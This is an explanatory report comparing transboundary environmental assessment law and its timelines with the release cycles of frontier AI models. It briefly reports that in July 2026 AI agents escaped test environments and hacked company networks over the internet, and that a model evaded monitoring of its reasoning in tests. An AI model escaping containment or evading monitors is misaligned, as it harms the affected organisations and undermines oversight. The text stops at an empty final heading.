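# Transboundary assessment timelines and frontier AI release cycles

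## How states assess hazardous activities across borders, and how this bears on AI

Transboundary assessment is a procedure of international environmental law. Before deciding whether to carry out or permit a hazardous activity, a state uses it to assess how the activity could affect people, property and the environment in other states, and to ask for those states' views. The procedure developed around smelters, pulp mills, dams and power stations. Lawyers and policy researchers now ask whether similar duties should apply to the most capable AI models, whose misuse or malfunction in one country could do serious damage in another. No treaty in force applies such a procedure to these models.

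### The four steps

Suppose a company wants to build a coal-fired power plant ten kilometres from a border, and the wind usually blows towards the neighbouring country. The country that has to license the plant is the state of origin, and the country downwind is the affected state. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) is the fullest general statement of what the state of origin owes the affected state, and those duties can be summarised in four steps.

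The state of origin begins by assessing the risk. Normally the company does the study under official guidelines, but the state must have an authority evaluate it and must accept responsibility for the conclusions. The study has to cover harm across the border, not just within the company's own country.

If the study shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin formally notifies the affected state, usually through diplomatic channels, and sends the technical information behind the assessment. This should include both the emission figures and the analysis the state of origin used to judge the risk.

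The state of origin must then wait for the neighbour to study the file before deciding on the licence. The articles cap this wait at six months. A standstill is any period in which the state may neither authorize nor carry out the activity because the procedure is still running.

The last step is consultation, which either state can request. The two states agree at the outset how long the talks should take, then discuss in good faith how to prevent or reduce the harm, in this case perhaps with better filters or a different site.

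The procedure does not require the neighbour's consent. If the talks fail, the state of origin may license the plant over the neighbour's objection, provided that it takes the neighbour's interests into account. The International Law Commission reasoned that without this option the affected state would in effect hold a veto, and might use the talks in bad faith to paralyse the project. The Commission also made clear that consultation must not be a formality on the way to a decision already made. The neighbour gets information and a chance to influence the project while it can still change, which is why the length of the wait matters.

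The procedure applies only when there is a risk of "significant" harm, which the Commission uses to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Risk combines probability and magnitude, so a small chance of disaster qualifies, as does a high chance of lesser damage. The states need not share a border. Both points make the articles easier to apply to AI, where much of the feared harm is improbable, very large and far from its source. The duties continue after the first licence. A major change to the activity needs a new authorization, and an activity that looked safe at the start can come within the articles later, as scientific knowledge grows. The Commission decided against attaching a list of hazardous activities, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make it out of date.

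### Where the duties come from

The 2001 articles are not a treaty, so they bind a state only so far as they match customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. They were completed by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that helps the United Nations General Assembly codify and develop international law. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject when it completed the articles, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Assembly "took note" of them. Their purpose was modest from the beginning, as the first rapporteur on the topic, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted regimes that would regulate dangerous but lawful activities "without recourse to prohibition".

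The Espoo Convention is a binding treaty of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017) contains the amended text. States adopted it in Espoo, Finland, in February 1991, and it entered into force in September 1997, according to UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention*. UN Today's *When decisions cross borders assessing environmental impacts* counts 45 parties. Unlike the 2001 articles, the convention lists the activities it covers, including thermal power stations and oil refineries. If a listed activity is likely to do significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify its neighbours no later than it informs its own public, and people living across the border must have an equivalent opportunity to take part. The state of origin then sends the affected state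 its final decision with reasons. It may withhold information under national rules that protect trade secrets or national security, an exception that governments and AI developers would probably want to use often.

Customary international law applies even to states that have signed no relevant treaty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, set out the customary duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm at length in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It traced the duty to the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, which concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the Court had held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects of this kind, and in 2015 it had applied the underlying principle to proposed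 activities generally. In 2025 it treated these rulings as instances of a wider duty to assess environmental risks, and left the content of each assessment largely to the state conducting it. The Court was more guarded about notification and consultation. It derived them from due diligence, the duty to make a serious effort at prevention without guaranteeing success, but said that due diligence only "sometimes" implies them. The planned activity must create a risk of significant harm, and consultation must be necessary to determine the right preventive measures. An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, but it is strong evidence of what customary law requires.

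The opinion is relevant to AI because of the kind of harm it dealt with. Several governments had argued that the duty of prevention could not apply to something as cumulative and global as climate change. The Court disagreed, and a commentary on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog welcomes that decision. Advitiya Pathak's *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026), on the same blog, goes much further. It argues that the old procedure presupposed a discrete project, an identifiable neighbour and harm close by, and that a single paragraph of the opinion replaces this model with a continuing duty towards the international community as a whole. One paragraph is limited support for so broad a reading, and Pathak acknowledges a narrower one, in which the Court merely added a factor to the assessment of individual fossil fuel projects. Still, other bodies are moving in the same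 direction. A 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, calls for prior assessment, notification and consultation where an activity may harm areas that belong to no state.

It is less settled how much due diligence requires of states outside environmental law. The International Law Commission added the general topic of due diligence to its programme in 2025, and its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged a lack of clarity in her first report in April 2026, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

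### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. To train one, a developer uses thousands of specialized chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The model is released when people outside the company can use it. The developer can offer it as an online service, which can later be changed or withdrawn, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which is irreversible. In a limited release, only selected partners get access, either before the public or instead of it. Capability is hard to measure directly, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation that went into training instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU's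 AI Act, 10²⁶ in a US executive order that has since lapsed, and 10²¹ to 10²⁵ in proposals for treaties. These thresholds serve as a first filter, but any fixed number becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

### Why writers extend the duties to AI

The main argument for doing so is that a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would not stop at the border of the state whose company had trained the model. An article in the online journal Just Security cites a finding that AI can already help non-experts design dangerous biological agents, and that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, likens technological risk to ecological risk, describing both as cumulative, transboundary and possibly irreversible, and adds that autonomous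 systems strain the law further because they change how much control anyone can exercise.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent and Anthropic's Claude models got out of their test environments and hacked company networks over the open internet. The law firm Buchalter's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) treats the episode as a turning point for legal intervention. If a model can do damage abroad during testing, an assessment procedure that applies only to release begins too late to address that danger.

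Writers disagree about which rule creates the duty. Another Just Security article relies on due diligence, arguing that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies on the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing action against grave and irreversible harm. It treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life in human rights law to derive a positive obligation on states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. This argument has the advantage of not requiring the harm to be environmental. But a duty to regulate is much vaguer than a duty to send a neighbouring state documents and wait for its reply, and does not automatically include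 that duty.

### What stands in the way

The 2001 articles apply to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission chose this phrase to exclude damage from monetary and socio-economic policy, so it was not thinking of software. Its commentary is still hard to apply to AI, because the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity itself. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes, but not the possibility that someone later uses the weapons in war, because that use does not follow from the stockpiling.

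A terrorist who gets help from a released model looks more like the second case than the first, because the harm is physical but depends on another person's decision. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and disables a hospital's computers is closer to the explosion, although it is debatable whether an attack made of code has a "physical" origin. Data centres are the only part of AI that fits easily. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* (a 2025 preprint) applies the transboundary harm duty to the carbon emissions and water use of 247 AI-related construction projects, but does not address what the models running in them can do.

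The UNECE's Espoo Convention is also hard to apply to AI. It covers impacts with a physical origin in another party's territory, but not those that are exclusively global. Parties can agree to treat an unlisted activity as listed, but they would first have to accept that a model has an impact on the environment, which in the treaty includes human health and safety. Deciding whom to notify would also be harder than for a power plant with a few neighbours downwind, because an online model may have users and victims in almost every country.

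Assessing an AI model is harder than assessing a chimney, for which engineers can estimate how much sulphur will fall on a given valley. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, and cite the UK's AI institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The affected state would also have trouble checking the information it received because, according to the Just Security article on biological and cyber risks, there is no credible way to verify a developer's claims about its training runs or safety measures.

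AI legislation has not filled the gap in cross-border assessment. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024, which Druzin and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its principles are deliberately general, and they do not create a procedure for other states to assess a frontier model before release. The EU's AI Act regulates providers on the EU market, but it does not give a foreign government the right to be consulted before a developer in another country releases a model.

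### What the recent literature proposes

Most of the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would create something other than a transboundary assessment. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit any model above a computation threshold and could pause its development if the risk was unacceptable. That power makes the proposal considerably stronger than consultation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter still. Its draft treaty would ban development towards AI far beyond human ability and permit some lesser activities only under international supervision. Transboundary assessment presupposes a lawful activity, so it would not apply to anything the treaty banned.

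Other authors focus on responding to harm after it occurs. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that prediction is inherently limited for systems that keep changing in use, and studies compensation schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries as possible models for cross-border AI harm. Oweke, in *Who is accountable when AI goes global*, asks whether the United Nations could coordinate today's patchwork of national rules, which can itself worsen cross-border harm.

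Very little of this writing deals with time. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a window of about 72 hours for reporting a serious incident once it has happened. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review discuss how often to revise the computation threshold, with suggestions from once a year to every couple of months. The literature has hardly begun to work out how long another government should have to study a model before its release, or what the developer may do in the meantime.

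If states' duties to assess cross-border hazards are to mean anything for AI, it is hard to avoid the question of whether a procedure built for slow projects can govern a product that changes quickly. A power plant takes years to plan and build and then runs for decades, so a neighbouring state can take some months to reply without making the project pointless. A developer may train, test and release a model within months, and replace it not long afterwards.

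## The standstill duty and how long transboundary assessments take

People who call transboundary assessment too slow for AI may mean either the standstill or the whole procedure. The treaties that limit the length of the standstill allow at most about a year and a half. The whole procedure, from the first study to the final decision, usually has no legal time limit and tends to take one to three years. Much of that time is spent on work inside the state of origin rather than on waiting for foreign governments.

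### What the standstill forbids

Article 8(2) of the 2001 articles forbids the state of origin from taking "any decision on authorization" while it awaits a neighbour's response, for up to six months. The standstill ends sooner if the neighbour replies sooner. The International Law Commission thought six months should generally be enough for a state to evaluate the data and reach its own conclusion.

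The standstill duty binds the state and affects a company only by delaying its licence. If a government does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, it has no decision to delay.

Article 8 has no rule for incomplete files. The state of origin must send the information it has and pass on later data as they become available, but new material does not restart the six-month period. A neighbour that received an important test result five months in would have one month left to study it.

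It is also unclear whether the standstill continues during consultation. Article 9 requires only a "reasonable time frame" for the talks and suggests no number. It lets the state of origin go ahead if the talks fail, which implies that the decision comes after them, but it does not expressly forbid an earlier decision. The Commission accepts in its commentary that consultation can also take place while an activity is already under way. A state of origin that wants to move quickly could argue that it is free to decide on the day the reply arrives.

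Article 11 offers weaker protection to a neighbouring state that has not been notified of an activity. A state with reasonable grounds to think it is at risk can ask for notification, giving its reasons in writing. If the state of origin still sees no need to notify, the two must promptly start talks on request. During the talks, the affected state can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. A foreign government that first heard of an AI model after it went on sale would be in roughly this position, and would have to make its case before anything stopped.

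### Eighteen months on shared rivers

The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty on the use of shared rivers and lakes for purposes other than navigation, sets time limits that the 2001 articles leave open. Article 13 gives the notified state six months to study a plan and reply. If the evaluation is especially difficult, that state can request another six months. Under article 14, the notifying state may not carry out the plan during this time, or let anyone else do so, without the notified state's consent. If the notified state objects, the states start talks, and article 17 allows the notified state to request a further six-month standstill when it sends the objection.

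The three periods add up to eighteen months, the most the default rules allow. Many cases should take less, because the second and third periods apply only on request and the states can agree on shorter ones. If the notified state does not reply in time, the notifying state may proceed with the plan as notified. However, the convention sets no date by which talks must begin after an objection, so some time can pass between the reply and the last six months. The notifying state's own studies come before the first period. The only exception to the wait is for measures of the utmost urgency.

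### Pulp Mills: authorizing first and notifying later

The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) concerned a standstill that one side had ignored. Argentina and Uruguay manage their border river through a joint commission under a 1975 treaty. A state that plans works on the river informs the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause the other state significant damage. If the commission finds that it might, or cannot decide, the planning state notifies the other, which has 180 days to respond. The 180 days start only once the complete file has arrived, and the commission can extend them for a complex plan. If the notified state objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate. Without extensions, the periods total 390 days, or about thirteen months.

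Uruguay authorized a pulp mill before it sent Argentina the environmental study. The Spanish company ENCE, through a subsidiary, had submitted the study to the Uruguayan authorities in July 2002. The river commission asked Uruguay for a copy in October 2002 and again in April 2003, but received a summary written for the public. Uruguay issued the initial environmental authorization on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the study on 27 October.

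The delay was longer for the second mill, which the Finnish company Botnia planned a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay authorized it on 14 February 2005 but did not begin sending Argentina the file until August, and finished only in January 2006. In the meantime, Uruguay approved the clearing of the site, a port, and the mill's chimney and foundations. The two governments set up a technical group in May 2005 and gave it 180 days to resolve the dispute. The group met twelve times, but Uruguay declared the talks a failure on 31 January 2006 and Argentina did so on 3 February.

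Uruguay accepted before the Court that international law barred it from carrying out a project during negotiations. It argued, however, that foundations and similar works were merely preparatory and did not prevent the talks from reaching a result. The Court rejected this exception because the work was an integral part of building the mills. It held that Uruguay could neither build nor authorize building while the procedure was running. The Court based this on the treaty's purpose, the duty to negotiate in good faith, and the treaty's rule that work may start if the notified state raises no objection in time. It reasoned that negotiating would be pointless if the planning state had already gone ahead.

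This reasoning helps fill the gap in article 9 of the 2001 articles. The judges were interpreting the 1975 treaty rather than the articles, but they described it as perfectly in keeping with general international law on the subject. That makes it hard to argue that a state of origin may decide while the talks continue. The judgment also makes it risky to authorize a project in stages and treat the early stages as exempt.

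Argentina argued that the standstill barred Uruguay from building until the Court had ruled, because the treaty lets either state bring an unresolved dispute to the Court. Uruguay answered that this would let one state block the other's development, and cited article 9 of the 2001 articles. The Court agreed with Uruguay on this point, because the treaty did not prohibit construction after the negotiation period and did not make the Court responsible for deciding whether a mill should be built. Uruguay could therefore build at its own risk from 3 February 2006. On Argentina's reading, it would have had to wait more than four years longer, until the judgment of April 2010.

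By the time of the judgment, Botnia's mill had been operating for over two years, and Argentina asked for its removal. The Court refused because Uruguay had been free to build once the talks were over, and the evidence did not show that the mill had broken the treaty's pollution rules. The Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, but it treated this finding as sufficient satisfaction for Argentina and awarded no compensation. (ENCE chose not to build its mill on the planned site.) A government could reasonably conclude that breaking a standstill has few consequences as long as the activity turns out to be harmless. The judgment does not settle what Uruguay would have owed if the mill had polluted the river.

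Compliance might not have delayed Uruguay much either. Botnia applied for its authorization on 31 March 2004. If Uruguay had gone to the commission that day with a complete file, and each stage had used its full time, the 390 days would have ended on 25 April 2005, ten weeks after Uruguay actually authorized the mill. This is a best case, since first applications are rarely complete (Botnia supplemented its own a week later) and the commission could have extended the period. But it suggests that a long standstill delays a project much less when the foreign review runs alongside the domestic one.

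### Antarctica: one procedure for many states

The river treaties deal mainly with two or a few neighbours. An AI model available online could affect almost every country, which makes the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, a closer precedent. Antarctica has no single affected state, so a government planning a large activity there, such as a new research station, consults all the parties at once.

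The full procedure applies to activities likely to have more than a "minor or transitory" impact. The state planning the activity publishes a draft evaluation and sends it to all parties, which have 90 days to comment. It must also send the draft to the protocol's environmental committee at least 120 days before the next annual Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting. The state may not make its final decision until that meeting has had an opportunity to consider the draft. It then publishes a final evaluation that addresses the comments, at least 60 days before work starts. The meeting can criticize the project but cannot forbid it.

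At its fastest this takes about six months, counting the 120 days before the meeting and the 60 days after the final evaluation. A draft that missed the 120-day deadline by one day would otherwise have to wait about sixteen months for the following year's meeting, but the protocol limits the delay from awaiting a meeting to fifteen months after the draft was circulated. Most of that time would be spent waiting for the governments' annual meeting rather than reading the document. A body that met every month, or could decide in writing, could keep the same procedure and avoid most of the delay.

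The four sets of rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Time to reply | Time for talks | Longest wait under the default rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 articles | Up to 6 months | A "reasonable time frame" agreed by the states | No fixed total |
| UN Watercourses Convention | 6 months, plus 6 on request | 6 months on request | 18 months |
| River Uruguay treaty | 30 days for the commission, then 180 for the other state | 180 days | 390 days, unless the commission extends the time to reply |
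| Antarctic protocol | 90 days for comments | Discussion at the annual meeting | 15 months until the decision |

### How long the procedures take in practice

The Espoo Convention sets no fixed number of days for a reply or for consultation, so only practice shows how long its procedure takes. UNECE's *Review of Implementation of the Convention* (2008) summarizes what governments reported for 2003 to 2005. Most answers fell between eight months and three years. The shortest case, the renovation of a power plant in Estonia, took eight months. Finland and Norway put the usual length at one to two years, and Austria at one to three. Bulgaria needed fifteen months for a nuclear power plant, and the United Kingdom three years for seabed dredging projects. Slovakia reported "several years", and a Croatian hydropower procedure that began in 2001 was still unfinished in May 2006.

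These are rough estimates by officials. In the procedure for a Bulgarian nuclear plant, Bulgaria counted about two months for notification and six for public hearings, while Romania counted four weeks for notification and four months for hearings.

The individual steps were much shorter than the totals. Notification and response took a month in Lithuania, four to six weeks in Romania and two months in Kyrgyzstan, while France considered ten weeks sufficient. Several governments said a "reasonable time" to respond to a notification was about 30 days, often with a possible extension. Germany allowed six to eight weeks for the full assessment documents. The affected state thus usually answered in one or two months, well under the six months that the 2001 articles permit. Consultation could last longer, and took five months in Switzerland.

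Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland added that a transboundary procedure took, or should take, about as long as a purely domestic one. If they are right, environmental assessment itself takes most of the time, and involving a foreign state adds little when the two procedures run in parallel.

These timings are two decades old. UNECE's working group discussed a draft of the convention's eighth implementation review in Geneva in June 2026, ahead of a meeting of the parties scheduled for 1 to 4 December. In its statement on the draft, the EU addressed unclear provisions and the quality of national reports, but not the length of procedures. However, it also proposed fact sheets for the next three years on digital tools and efficient assessment, which suggests that governments still want a faster procedure.

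More recent figures cover environmental assessments within the EU, most of which have no cross-border element. The European Commission's *Collection of information and data on the implementation* (2024), a study by three consultancies, draws on questionnaires from all 27 member states and estimates an average of 20.6 months. The consultants averaged each step separately and added the results. Different countries supplied data for different steps, and only four gave an average for the last one, so the total is not an average of complete procedures. Estonia, which timed the process as a whole, reported a similar average of 22 months, with a range of 10 to 42.

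A 2010 study put the figure at 11.3 months, so assessments appear to take almost twice as long as they did then. The consultants could not attribute the increase to EU law, whose requirements had stayed broadly the same, or to workload, since many countries were carrying out fewer assessments than before. They suspected that more complex projects were the cause. They also warned that the two studies used different questions, so some of the increase may not be real.

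Durations varied widely around the averages. In Italy, deciding whether a project needed an assessment took eleven months on average and 70 months in the worst case. For the steps with the longest maximum times, the average was generally much closer to the minimum, so a few very slow projects account for the extreme figures. A government could therefore speed up the procedure somewhat just by setting a firm time limit for each step.

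### What the time goes on

Studies take up part of the time. Ecologists may have to observe a site through several seasons, and engineers have to model where smoke or waste water will go. The developer also has to compare alternatives, including other locations. Poor studies cause further delay. Eight EU members told the European Commission that missing or inadequate documents had held up their procedures, and Poland described repeated requests to investors for more information. Croatia found that it had to amend assessment documents after the affected state commented, when it could have involved that state in deciding what to study.

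Translation was a surprisingly large burden in the Espoo cases. The convention has no rule on translation, and Austria and Germany both complained to UNECE about the cost and delay when documents reached them only in Czech. Hungary would first translate the table of contents to find out which parts it needed, and still had difficulty meeting deadlines. Machine translation is much better now and should save much of this time, although someone still has to check the technical terms. In June 2026 the parties to the convention were considering a draft decision on using AI in assessments, and the EU and its members preferred regular discussions to a formal task force.

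Public hearings take time because people need notice, access to the documents and a chance to respond. In the Bulgarian nuclear case, hearings in the countries concerned took four to six months, according to differing government accounts, including one month in which the public could read the file. Timetables also clash. Norway reported that the states' procedures did not fit together, and Sweden had trouble when consultation fell in the summer holidays. Sometimes the affected state causes the delay. The United Kingdom, for example, had difficulty getting other states to say whether they wanted to take part.

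The time spent on these assessments improved some projects. Kyrgyzstan said the procedure led to substantial environmental improvements in the design of a gold mine, and the United Kingdom said it led to a smaller dredging area. Sweden was not aware of any such benefit.

Assessing an AI model does not require every one of these steps. A model has no site, so nobody has to survey the local wildlife, compare locations or hold a meeting in the nearest town. The EU averages give a rough idea of how much time skipping those steps could save.

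| Step in an EU assessment | Average length | What would remain for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the project needs an assessment | 3.7 months | Very little, if a fixed threshold decides |
| Deciding what to study | 3.8 months | Very little, if a standard set of tests exists |
| Environmental report | 5.3 months | Safety tests and a report on them |
| Public consultation | 2.1 months | Comments from other governments, and perhaps from the public |
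| Reasoned conclusion by the authority | 3.5 months | The same task |
| Permission to build | 2.2 months | Nothing separate, as the authority could decide on release in its conclusion |

Leaving out the two preliminary decisions and the building permit shortens the process from 20.6 months to 10.9. This is only an illustration, since safety tests on a model need not take as long as an environmental report on a motorway. The two preliminary decisions could be left out only if governments had already agreed on a threshold and a set of tests, which is a considerable task.

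The remaining steps depend heavily on experts, who are already in short supply at environmental authorities. Ten EU members blamed delays on a shortage of expertise, staff or resources, making this the most commonly cited cause. The shortage would probably be worse for frontier AI, because far fewer officials know how to evaluate a model than how to evaluate a road. Difficult subjects also take longer to assess, even when officials are competent. In Romania's Espoo cases, the review stage generally took six to eight weeks, but it took six months for a nuclear power plant.

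## How fast frontier models are trained, tested and released

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new best model about every nine to eleven weeks. If their cheaper models are included, the gap was six or seven weeks. Each developer works on several models at once, so a single model can take much longer to make. The facts another government would most want to see, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computers, become known only near the end of the process. Developers publish little about how long anyone gets to check them.

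### GPT-6 Astra from planning to release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model is a good example because the company has described parts of the last weeks before its release in some detail.

A company begins development by choosing the model's size, preparing the data and reserving chips that it could otherwise use for research or to serve customers. Developers rarely publish how long this planning takes. Pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from data, usually takes weeks or months. OpenAI did not give pretraining dates for GPT-6 Astra. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

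The last two belong mostly to post-training, in which the developer teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Reinforcement learning does this by rewarding successful attempts. A developer can post-train an existing model further and sell the result as a new version without repeating all of pretraining. This is probably one reason new versions now come out so quickly. Another is that the work on different models overlaps. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8, which is too little time to train a frontier model.

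Employees start using a model well before the public does. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. That figure covers all the company's agents, not just Astra. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 for large software migrations during prerelease testing, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

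Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Kahn reports that early evidence of Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to tighten internal security. OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

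Some of this testing must have happened very late. OpenAI tested Astra on software vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026, so that the model could not have remembered them from its training data. It cannot have finished assembling that test long before the launch on 3 September. It built another test around the July escape, in which its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. A safety file that OpenAI compiled in June could not have included results from either test.

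### When there is something to assess

The stages differ in what they could tell a foreign assessor.

| Stage | Known duration | What an assessor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and chip allocation | Rarely published | Who is training the model, where, and with how much computation |
| Pretraining | Usually weeks or months | Computation actually used, and early signs of general ability |
| Post-training | Rarely published | First meaningful results on dangerous capabilities |
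| Internal use and safety testing | Days to six months | How the model behaves as an agent, and whether its safeguards work |
| Limited release | Days to about nine weeks | How outside users fare with it |
| General release | About five and a half months until the model leaves some of the developer's own apps | Misuse and failures in practice |
| Later updates | Every few weeks | Effects of changed behaviour or safeguards |

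A government could notify others when a training run is planned, since it would already know whether the run would exceed an agreed computation threshold. But the notice would contain very little information about the hazard. Dangerous capabilities often depend on whether a model can use tools and keep working on a long task. A developer cannot test that properly until post-training is well advanced, and even then the essential facts are only preliminary.

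Evidence about safeguards comes even later. A developer can test what a model does without safeguards as soon as the model works reasonably well, but needs something close to the final product to test whether users can get around them. An assessor needs both results, because the test without safeguards shows how much damage is possible if they fail.

Better access might not make the evidence easier to interpret. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress and hopes voluntary slowdowns become commonplace. If he is right, testing could take up a larger share of development.

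### Sixteen months of releases

The table below lists the main general-purpose models. It leaves out the smallest models and those made for a single purpose, such as coding or voice. It also leaves out GPT-5.3, which OpenAI offered only in coding and chat versions. A dagger marks a model that was not its developer's best generally available model at launch (the Google column has no daggers). "By" means the model had appeared by that date but may have launched earlier.

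| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (7th) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5th) | |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29th) | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (13th) | Claude Opus 4.5 (24th) | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (11th) | | |
| February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th), Claude Sonnet 4.6† (17th) | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5th) | | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (24th) | Claude Opus 4.7 (16th) | |
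| May 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.8 (28th) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19th) |
| June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5 (9th), Claude Sonnet 5† (30th) | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9th) | Claude Opus 5† (24th) | |
| August 2026 | | | Gemini 3.6 Flash (by the 5th) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol† (by the 29th), GPT-6.1 Sol† (29th) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (by the 3rd) |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra† (26th) | Claude Opus 5.5† (by the 15th) | Gemini 4 Argon (by the end of the month) |
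| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17th) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th), Claude Sonnet 5.5† (by the 9th) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10th), Hydrogen (12th), Neon (18th) |

The OpenAI dates up to July 2026 come from OpenAI's *Changelog* for its API, which other companies use to build its models into their software. The date for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from OpenAI's release notes. The date for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements and has entries for GPT-6.2 Astra on both 17 and 18 November. Most of the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, but the date for Opus 4.1 comes from its *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The Google column begins after the Gemini 3 and 3.1 models and uses Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for May, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) for August and Releasebot's *Gemini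 API Updates & Release Notes* for November.

For models that were their developer's best at launch, the median gap between releases is 75 days at OpenAI and 62.5 at Anthropic. Including the cheaper models with exact dates reduces the medians to 50 and 42 days. Some of Google's dates are missing, so its median cannot be calculated, but the first and last dates give an average gap of 30.5 days across the seven models listed. Counting the three Gemini 4 launches of November as one raises that average to 44 days.

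The time between releases of each developer's best models did not clearly shrink over the period. OpenAI's last three gaps were 76, 56 and 75 days, and Anthropic's last two were 84 and 69. A procedure limited to best models would therefore have applied to new releases at a fairly steady rate, despite the general impression that releases were accelerating.

### Why published counts differ

Some much shorter intervals in circulation are correct, but they measure the time between releases by any developer. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto points out that the industry figure largely reflects more companies releasing models at the same time. In 2026 the average gap was 29 days for Anthropic and 35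 for OpenAI.

The Anthropic figure matches the table, which lists six Anthropic models released between 5 February and 30 June 2026, an average of exactly 29 days apart. This is lower than the 42-day median above mainly because it covers only Anthropic's busiest months. Two of the six were Sonnet models, which were not Anthropic's best at the time.

The gap between releases is also shorter when the count includes specialized versions. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 separate launch dates for GPT-5 series models between 7 August 2025 and 7 August 2026, or one every 28 days, including coding, cybersecurity and small versions. GPT-5 and the five models that succeeded it as OpenAI's best, ending with GPT-5.6, came out 67 days apart on average.

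A stricter count includes only models that beat every earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) analysed these record-setting models separately from all the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also filled in values for the days between releases, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Three of its four measures still showed capabilities accelerating, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Release counts and capability trends are therefore separate evidence, since models can improve by larger steps while the pace of releases stays steady.

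For cross-border assessment, the most useful count is of models that might introduce a new hazard. That count is closer to the number of record-setting models than to the number of all new releases, although a cheap model can also matter if it makes an existing hazard accessible to more people. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) describes a general shift from major launches to rapid improvements in capability, cost and speed. Opus 5 nearly matched Fable 5 on many tasks at half the price.

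Segreto also extrapolates the trend. In the base case, Anthropic would release a model every day by about 2031 and OpenAI by 2033. Segreto is rightly sceptical of this result. Part of the recent speed-up came from switching from occasional flagships to frequent smaller updates, which a company can do only once.

### How long testers have had

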